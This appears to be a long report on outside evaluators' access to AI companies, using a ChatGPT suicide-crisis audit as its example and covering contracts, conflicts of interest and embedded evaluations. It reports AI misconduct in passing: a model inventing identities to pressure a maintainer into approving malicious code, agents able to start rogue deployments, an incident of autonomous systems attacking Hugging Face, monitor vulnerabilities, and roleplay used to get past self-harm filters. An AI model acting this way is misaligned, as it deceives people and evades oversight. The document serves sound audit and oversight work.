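The matrix also leaves out users' conversations, which are the most sensitive material in a crisis audit. A suicidal person may describe a town, a job and a family quarrel, and a relative could recognise the story even after the company had removed every name. The company could lose its users' trust even if nobody stole anything.

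In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model leaked onto BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who works through an API has no copy to leak, but log-probabilities are riskier to share than ordinary replies because an expert can use them to work out details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They suggest that each company appoint one person to handle evaluators' requests, and that both sides start from a shared standard such as AEF-1.

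Several controls can reduce these risks:

- **On-site reading** suits internal test reports. The auditor reads them in the company's offices and takes notes but no copies, which makes a leak less likely but also makes it harder to recheck the analysis later.
- **A secure room** can hold users' conversations or a model with its safeguards off, on computers that record every action and block exports. Its digital equivalent is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which an evaluator can run tests without being able to copy the model. Enclaves still need all parties online at once. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but in 2025 called it "currently unfeasible".
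- **Staged disclosure** starts with a summary and adds detail when a result raises a question. OpenAI works in roughly this way: evaluators get public or nearly finished models by default and deeper access when the evaluation requires it. The drawback is that each new request uses up testing time.
- **Analysis by the company** keeps the data where it is. The evaluator writes the instructions, company staff run them and the evaluator receives only the results. Transluce's patterns came from an arrangement of this type.

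The last control depends most on the company's honesty. An evaluator could test it by holding some conversations from ordinary accounts beforehand, without telling the company which accounts they are, and checking whether the analysis finds them. The agreement would have to permit this. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logins that expire automatically, since someone else could use an account that nobody closes.

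### Who decides what is necessary

The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to give evaluators "only the minimum information necessary", and only after the evaluators show that they can protect it. It accepts that evaluators' needs differ. Someone confirming a company's results may need the model and a record of the methods, while someone applying new tests needs more time with the model.

That principle can still allow extensive access. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that an assessor may need a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, to repeat a company's test. Checking OpenAI's 91% figure would therefore require, at minimum, most of what outsiders lack. Hurel and colleagues likewise want evaluators to request no more than their task requires, but enough to complete it.

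The main disagreement is over who decides what access is necessary. Brundage and colleagues make deep, secure access part of the definition of an audit. Charnock and colleagues argue that information about internal tests and safeguards helps outsiders find a company's blind spots, and that existing controls can deal with most of the security risk. An evaluator can hardly justify a request for a test report without knowing that the report exists, so a company that released only what evaluators could justify in advance would keep outsiders from finding its blind spots as well as its secrets. A simple remedy is for the evaluator to ask first for an index of all relevant tests and documents, with titles and dates, and choose from that.

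### A worked request for a crisis audit

Suppose an auditor wants to check OpenAI's October 2025 claims and how ChatGPT handles crises today. The request could look like this:

| Question | Least intrusive access that answers it | What the auditor can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Does the app show people in crisis the right local help? | Test accounts for adults and teenagers in each country, which the company agrees not to block | Internal data |
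| Did the October model respond better than the August one? | API access to both versions, with filters on and off | Copies of the models; helpful-only versions |
| Does the filter recognise danger? | Its score and action for each of the auditor's test conversations | The filter's code |
| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | Reasoning text from a random sample of the auditor's test conversations | Reasoning text from real users' chats; model internals |
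| Is the 91% accurate? | On-site reading of the test conversations, scoring rules and scored replies, and a rerun by staff while the auditor watches | A copy of the test to take away |
| Is the 65% accurate? | A secure room where the auditor's clinicians score redacted conversations from both periods | Names, account details and exports |
| Did staff run the promised tests before each release? | Dated test logs, release approvals, and interviews with whoever ran the tests and whoever approved the release | Documents about unrelated risks |

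Checking the 65% figure requires the most intrusive kind of access, because people have to read some of the conversations. Users' privacy would be better protected if OpenAI ran the whole analysis and sent only totals, but OpenAI's software would then decide which conversations counted, and the auditor needs to measure that software's mistakes too.

Staff don't have to read very many conversations, provided the auditor chooses the sample carefully. By OpenAI's estimate, 10,000 users picked at random in one week would include only about 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The auditor should therefore have staff sample mostly from conversations that the detector flagged or almost flagged, and add a smaller random sample of the rest. If staff record each conversation's chance of selection, the auditor can correct for the uneven sampling. The auditor could use planted conversations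 to check whether staff searched where they were told to, but only if it planted them during the period under study. It is too late to do that for claims about 2025, so the auditor would have to watch staff draw the sample.

Scoring 1,000 conversations from each period would take about 670 hours if two clinicians read each conversation for ten minutes. Five clinicians reading for six hours a day would need 22 working days, which is already more than the Code's 20. The auditor should ask for that time on top of the testing period, and ask OpenAI at the outset to preserve both model versions and the conversations. If OpenAI has already deleted the August 2025 conversations, no form of access will recover the baseline.

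If OpenAI agrees to everything except the secure room, the auditor could still report on the app, the two models and the 91% figure, but should list the 65% figure as unchecked.

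## Writing the agreement between evaluator and developer

An auditor and a developer who have agreed on access still need a contract. The auditor should draft every clause with an unfavourable report in mind, because a developer has little reason to interfere with a favourable one.

Three published texts can help. The first is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which combines minimum conditions with a disclosure checklist. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose potential conflicts with each evaluation.

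For its crisis study, Transluce published its AEF-1 disclosure and a template of the legal agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The template is useful in negotiations because a developer that rejects one of its terms has to explain why three large companies signed similar agreements. It doesn't show what each company negotiated, so it is worth asking Transluce where the signed versions differ.

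The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 now has more than 200 signatories, by Transluce's count. They set five conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company.
2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms.
4. The company does not retaliate.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees.

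The wordings below are illustrations for a crisis audit, not quotations from those texts, and a lawyer would have to adapt them.

| Clause | Weak wording | What the weak wording allows | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The developer may adjust the scope as needed." | The developer drops farewell notes from the tests after bad early results. | "The annex lists the questions, versions and access. Any change needs both sides' written consent, and the report lists it." |
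| Payment | "The developer pays once it accepts the final report." | The developer withholds the fee until the evaluator softens a finding. | "The developer pays the full fee to a neutral third party before testing. The third party releases it on fixed dates, whatever the findings." |
| Conflicts of interest | "No team member works for the developer." | A tester negotiates a job with the developer during the audit. | "Team members disclose work, job talks, shares and close personal ties involving the developer or its competitors in the past four years. The developer offers them no job until a year after publication." |
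| Confidentiality | "The evaluator keeps all information confidential." | The evaluator can't even reveal what access the developer refused. | "This duty covers only material the developer has marked confidential. The evaluator may always publish its methods, its access and this agreement." |
| Review of the draft | "The developer approves the report before publication." | The developer blocks the report. | "The developer has 15 working days to point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluator decides the wording." |
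| Publication and redaction | "The developer may redact confidential information." | The developer removes the failure rate, and readers never learn that it did. | "The developer may redact only to protect the interests listed in the annex, and gives a reason each time. The evaluator marks each redaction, states whether a finding depends on it, and publishes within 30 working days of sending the draft." |
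| Data handling | "The evaluator takes reasonable care of data." | The evaluator copies users' conversations to a laptop and keeps them for years. | "Conversations stay in the secure room. The evaluator reports any breach within 24 hours and destroys notes on individual users after a year." |
| Correction of errors | "The evaluator corrects any error the developer identifies." | The developer treats a clinical judgement it dislikes as an error. | "The evaluator corrects errors of fact, dates each correction and keeps the earlier version public. The developer may add a reply." |
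| Termination | "Either side may end the agreement at any time." | The developer stops the audit when it sees where the results are heading. | "The developer may end the agreement only for a serious breach. The evaluator may publish its findings so far and the reason the audit ended." |
| Retaliation | "Both sides act in good faith." | The developer sues, closes accounts or shuts the evaluator out of the next release. | "The developer does not sue, suspend accounts or withdraw access because of reasonable methods or unwelcome findings." |

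### Scope and payment

An evaluator can't rely on a company's public promises and has to get the access it wants written into the contract. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

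Even the open letter's wording on access would be too weak for a crisis audit. It exempts sensitive customer data, and OpenAI could use that exemption to withhold the conversations an auditor needs to check the 65% figure. The annex should therefore specify those conversations, the dates they cover and the secure room where clinicians will read them.

The contract should also settle who receives the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Although a contract can't make executives act on a finding, it can let the evaluator take the finding straight to the board, as the letter's signatories want, and require a written answer within a set time.

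The signatories rule out any reward that depends on the findings, but not a flat fee. They also reject evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a similar rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same post names Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Applying the letter's test to Accenture would require knowing what other business it does with Anthropic.

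Free computing is also a form of support. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, but that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. An evaluator that depends on free tokens has to stop when the company cuts them off, so the contract should set the amount in advance.

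### Drafts, redactions and deadlines

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, including an improvement to its method, and kept all its conclusions.

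A veto is a problem even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews the company let through, and they can't tell whether it blocked a harsher one unless the evaluator can reveal that such a review existed. In this case METR told readers about the veto and said it expected different terms in future.

Under the terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

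The same terms allowed the evaluator to disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The open letter's stricter wording might not have prevented the redactions. The letter would allow redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, and Anthropic could argue that information useful to its rivals is intellectual property. Readers of METR's assessment gained more from METR's right to describe what was missing than they would have from a shorter list of permitted reasons for redaction.

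A crisis audit therefore needs a list of results that the developer may not redact. For the 65% figure, the list should include the starting rate, the sample sizes, the detector's error rates and the number of serious faults. Without it, the auditor might confirm the figure while OpenAI kept the starting rate secret.

Some details should stay out of the report for safety reasons. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in an article that UK AISI summarises, argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive material such as test data on weapons and methods for defeating safeguards. In a crisis audit, this would include a prompt that reliably gets ChatGPT to give suicide methods. The evaluator can give the prompt to OpenAI, describe the fault in general terms and publish how often it occurred.

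Most of the rest can be public. Transluce released the simulated conversations from its crisis study, the simulated users' profiles, the scoring rubrics and over a million scoring results. It also released a privacy-preserving dataset on how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

The letter's signatories want a time limit on the redaction process but don't suggest a number of days. With the limits in the table, 15 working days for comments and 30 for publication, most findings would come out while people still use the version the evaluator tested. The contract should treat silence as consent, because a developer could otherwise delay a report by not replying. Each redaction should also have an end date, since a filter setting that needs protecting today may be harmless to publish once OpenAI has replaced the filter.

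### Data, errors and the end of the agreement

Evaluators are targets for attackers as well. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It's unclear whether an evaluator that has promised only "reasonable care" has to tell the developer about a near miss, so the contract should require this disclosure.

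A clinician reading recent crisis conversations may also find someone who is still in danger, which a standard data clause is unlikely to cover. The contract should name a person at the company whom the clinician must tell the same day, and state what the company will then do. Otherwise the confidentiality clause might seem to forbid the clinician from telling anyone.

Developers should see a draft of the report, because they sometimes catch mistakes. But a correction clause usually binds only the evaluator, and in an audit of safety claims the developer may be the one who is wrong. If the audit refutes a published claim, the contract should require the developer to correct the claim, or at least link to the report, on the page where the claim appears. It should also bar the developer from advertising the audit without stating which model version and which questions the evaluator examined.

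A termination clause needs to protect the evaluator's right to publish after the agreement ends. If that right ends with the agreement, the developer can suppress a finding by cancelling the agreement, however good the publication clause is.

The letter's signatories want evaluators to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and reliable funding even when their findings are unflattering. The contract should also cap the evaluator's liability. If a small non-profit owed unlimited damages for any breach of confidentiality, a developer could threaten it with bankruptcy over one disputed sentence, and the non-profit might well remove the sentence.

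### Conflicts of interest and the case against AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman has published two critiques of the Forum. In the first, he traced much of the evaluators' funding to charities backed by billionaires who also invest in AI companies. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reviewed the standard and found it full of loopholes. He objects that it runs to about 19 pages yet ignores the research on conflicts of interest, while medical journal editors manage with a policy of about one page.

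His objection about employment is largely right. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found this gap in actual evaluations. One member of METR's team was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the November assessment, and METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. A co-author of Transluce's crisis report had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. The same person is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce tested.

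However, Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also requires the evaluator to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and talks about a job surely qualify. Bak-Coleman's source for the METR case is METR's own disclosure, so METR's readers could learn about the talks. But Section 2.4 relies on the evaluator to judge what is relevant, which a direct question about such talks would have avoided.

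A contract can close this gap better than a checklist because it also binds the developer. The evaluator can promise that anyone who starts job talks with the developer will leave the evaluation team, and the developer can promise not to make job offers to the team.

AEF-1 also offers weak protection against influence by competitors. Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but doesn't mention control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls the firm. The contract could extend the ban on control to competitors in a few words. Banning every investment by a competitor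 would be harder, because it might exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

Donors are a harder problem. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* voluntarily gives some figures: in 2025, 32% of the organisation's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. But Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave the money, so the percentages leave out former employees who kept their shares and investors who never worked there. A contract could require the evaluator to name its large donors and any stakes they are known to hold, but it can't provide alternative funding, which depends on how the field pays for audits.

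Of the pressures on an evaluator, the hope of future access is the hardest for a contract to remove. An evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, even if nobody at the company has hinted that access depends on it. The developer could commit to, say, four evaluations over two years and agree to publish its reasons if it doesn't renew. That would help for most of the two years, but as the last evaluation approached, the evaluator would again have to worry about being invited back.

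No list of questions will cover every tie. Transluce's recusal rule names only spouses, partners and dependants, so it would miss Bak-Coleman's example of an evaluator whose sister runs the company. Bak-Coleman quotes a broader test from METR's policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a conflict. The contract could include that test and let someone outside both organisations apply it.

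The referral to AEF-1 is the only reply from the Forum's side that Bak-Coleman reports. He expects defenders to argue that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the public will judge the structure, whatever the individuals intend. None of the cases above shows that a tie changed a finding, and METR did publicly question Anthropic's view of its early-warning threshold. But an audit is meant to persuade people who can't check the evidence themselves, so ties that make them doubt it are a defect even if every finding is sound.

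### Researchers who have no agreement

Most outsiders who test chatbots have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service that every customer accepts. These terms commonly forbid people to bypass safeguards, run automated scripts in the consumer app or give false details about themselves. A realistic crisis test may break all three rules, for instance if the tester runs a script that simulates a 15-year-old using roleplay to get past a self-harm filter.

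The company may respond by suspending the account, which interrupts the study and can distort the results. If the company's software closes the accounts that reach the most dangerous exchanges, the worst conversations end early or never happen, and the product looks safer than it is. Researchers should report every suspension and how far the conversation had gone.

A company could also sue researchers for breaching its terms or, in the United States, try to invoke the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under that law over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager may not count as security research.

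A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith research. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI developers make two such promises: a legal one not to sue, and a technical one not to suspend researchers' accounts. Researchers need both because a company can end a study by suspending their accounts, without suing. Experts at the workshop that Stanford HAI described later that year also called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

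Anyone caught extracting dangerous information could claim to be a researcher. Developers could deal with this by making the promise depend on conduct, such as reporting serious flaws and leaving other people's data alone. They could also let universities vouch for researchers in advance, so that developers don't choose their own critics.

The agreements that companies announced in autumn 2026 don't meet this need, because they cover only the evaluators each company selected. The open letter's signatories ask for broader access for independent researchers, but their condition on retaliation protects only embedded evaluators. Other evaluators have to rely on the developer's published policy, and should read it as carefully as they would a contract.

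Suppose a developer's policy reads: "We will not take legal action against security researchers who report vulnerabilities privately." The developer could still close researchers' accounts, object to publication, or decide that a harmful reply to a suicidal user is not a vulnerability. A stronger version would be: "We will not sue or suspend anyone who tests the safety of our products in good faith, including the products' responses to vulnerable users. Researchers may publish their findings after giving us 30 days to respond."

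A researcher without that protection should save a dated copy of the terms and get legal advice before testing. They can also send the developer a short description of the study and ask for written permission. If the developer refuses, the researcher can still publish the request and the refusal.

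## What evaluators working inside AI companies have been able to establish

A researcher without an agreement with the developer can test only what the public can use. In 2026 a few organisations had access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which they used mainly to look for catastrophic risks from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The cases below show what an evaluator can learn from inside a company, though none of them is about users in crisis.

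### Internal models at four companies

METR did the work for its *Frontier Risk Report* in February and March 2026 and published the report in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without humans knowing.

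Someone testing only the public products could not have reached that conclusion, because it depends on unreleased models and on how well each company monitors them. But METR's summary gives the conclusion for AI companies in general. A crisis audit that pooled its results like this wouldn't help a school authority choose between two chatbots. Bak-Coleman adds that one person credited in the report had recently left OpenAI, which the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show.

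### How one Anthropic claim changed

Over several months, METR has also followed Anthropic's claim about how much AI speeds up the company's own research. If AI helps build better AI, a company may have less time to notice a danger before the next model arrives.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

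The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement may have been true, but its readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

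METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny, or roughly 27 person-weeks of work in total. The team interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and its own forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys among the material provided.

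Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR did not try out the unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that it hadn't asked to. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable, so METR reached no conclusion about that.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

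Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) That argument no longer worked with the internal models included. METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

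Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In Cotra's reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company wrote in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

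On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a committee of the House of Commons that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. In four months, Anthropic had moved from "not yet by a factor of 2" to accepting an estimate of about two. It's hard to know how much METR contributed to this change, because Anthropic's models were improving throughout and the company had the underlying data before METR did.

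### The promises of September 2026 and what followed

The leaders of five companies called for embedded evaluators in September, but some made more specific commitments than others. Anthropic says it committed to "stronger independent, third-party assessment of our models and safety practices". Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord. The Accord's pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators" is much easier to keep than Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by hiring one evaluator for one narrow job.

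Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require redactions. METR was already nine weeks into its assessment by then, so the November findings are weak evidence of what the new arrangement can achieve.

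Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors on 22 September, including time to fix findings before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
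| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, test results, flagged behaviour | It must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who approach it without prior approval |
| Goodfire | How a model behaves during training, judged from its internals | Model internals | It writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
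| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their reasoning text, selected tests, a large number of past transcripts | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |

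In December, it was too early to draw conclusions about what evaluators working inside AI companies could establish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's six weeks of work were not due to start until early December.

Critics said OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects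 to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It has no obvious reason to play down an arrangement it agreed to, so I think the critics are right on this point.

Evaluators can find vulnerabilities in a safeguard even with brief, narrow access. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Confirming that a safeguard works takes much longer and requires access to more of the system.

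### What public bodies obtained

Government testers have mostly examined what models can do. In December 2024, the American and British government institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They described it as a "partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time", limited to a specific set of domains, and wrote that judging the size of any risk would require looking at factors they had not covered. This type of evaluation can confirm or refute a developer's claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, but it can't show whether staff followed a safety procedure.

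Government tests can also reveal unexpected behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that during a UK AI Security Institute test, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code for a project they maintained on the code-sharing site GitHub. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

Parliament got less information than either the institute or METR, a small American non-profit. The chair of the Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions in METR's report, which covered evidence about public safety that METR had seen. White answered that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing material.

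### Whether access amounts to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. One way to defend the claim in its title is as follows:

1. Access gives an evaluator material that someone still has to interpret.
2. The company influences which material the evaluator sees.
3. The public sees only the part that the company lets the evaluator publish.
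4. Access alone therefore gives the public little reason to believe a safety claim.

METR's work at Anthropic supports the first premise. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the main estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The unpublished evidence did not resolve the uncertainty. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

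The second premise also holds, though to different degrees. Anthropic dropped the check on computing power but otherwise gave METR more than METR had expected. At OpenAI, Transluce will review tests that OpenAI has selected, and OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who review them. An evaluator can reduce the harm from these restrictions by reporting what it asked for. Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

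Anthropic has more or less conceded the third premise. It redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. White acknowledged that redacting this material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

A company shouldn't get credit merely for giving an evaluator access, but the public can still learn something from an evaluator whose evidence is secret. METR's statements have some credibility because it has contradicted Anthropic before, first over the February report and then over the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz also reports that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding. But METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The finding was also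 not entirely bad news for Anthropic, since White's letter cites fast progress as the reason for Amodei's call to slow the industry down.

A second evaluator with the same access could resolve more of these questions than further argument about METR's motives. Its own estimate would give readers a check on METR's judgement, even if Anthropic never published the redacted evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models.

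### What a crisis audit could copy

OpenAI's first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. Transluce, which ran the large crisis study, will examine other subjects at OpenAI. A crisis auditor would therefore need a separate agreement but could use much the same methods.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. NPR reports that two outside evaluators have already investigated one incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. A crisis auditor could ask a company for every serious complaint or staff report about self-harm over a fixed period, including those the company decided were not faults. For each one,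 the auditor would find out when staff learned of it, what they changed, and whether they added a similar conversation to their tests.

METR's worry about training applies here as well. Suppose OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the failures that its detector had flagged. The number of flagged failures would fall, but the model might still fail in conversations that the detector misses. The auditor could compare flagged failures with user complaints. If flagged failures fell by 65% while serious complaints per million users stayed level, the auditor should check whether the detector is missing failures. The difference alone would not prove that it is, because press coverage can also prompt people to complain.

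Fifteen staff interviews were enough to help METR in a fairly small project. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". A crisis auditor might speak to the engineers who maintain the detector, the clinicians who helped write the taxonomies, the support staff who read complaints and whoever approves releases.

What employees tell an evaluator may be hard to publish. Apollo Research can't report information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. An auditor under similar terms should use interviews to find out which documents to request. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team relaxed a filter in September to reduce false alarms, the auditor can ask for the record of that change. The auditor should also try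 to negotiate the right to talk privately to any employee, since someone with bad news may not come forward if the company has to be told first.

The two versions of Anthropic's August report are a good reason for auditors to ask for the internal version of any published claim. For OpenAI's 65% figure, that would be the original analysis, including the range of estimates and any doubts staff recorded. Auditors should also ask for dated scores for every model version tested between August and October 2025, including unreleased ones. If the self-harm score had moved up and down by ten points between versions, the rise from 77% to 91% would be much weaker evidence of a lasting improvement.

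The auditor should also arrange to return and test any fixes. OpenAI's patches to its monitoring system may well work, but METR has not checked them. If a company fixes a crisis-handling fault before the report comes out, the auditor should rerun the conversations that exposed the fault, add new ones, and publish the results from before and after the fix.

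## Testing a model with simulated users in crisis

An auditor can't ethically test a chatbot by sending suicidal people to it, so most evaluators use simulated users, which are models instructed to play a person with a defined history and condition. Another model, the automated judge, scores the conversations against a written rubric. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk and estimates that testing one company's model costs about $220.

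### How the method works

Clinicians first decide what makes a reply good or bad, then write criteria specific enough for a judge model to apply. The VERA-MH rubric has five dimensions, including whether the chatbot detects possible risk and whether it guides the user to human care. The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about specific faults. Questions about the most serious faults come first, and the first "yes" in a dimension determines its rating. In early versions, the judge read the whole rubric and chose a rating, and nobody could tell why it chose that one. Developers can now see which fault determined a rating, but not whether there were also less serious faults.

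Next, the evaluators write profiles for the simulated users. Clinicians chose the mix of VERA-MH's 100 profiles: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium, 30 at low and ten at none. Belli and colleagues assigned traits such as age, social isolation and past suicidal thoughts at random. Models drafted the biographies and clinicians checked them. The profiles don't specify race, because a model might play a stereotype. The ten users without risk are a control group, but the judge stops scoring a conversation when it finds no risk. A chatbot that referred everyone to a crisis line would apparently not be marked down for it, so an auditor who cares about false alarms has to score them separately.

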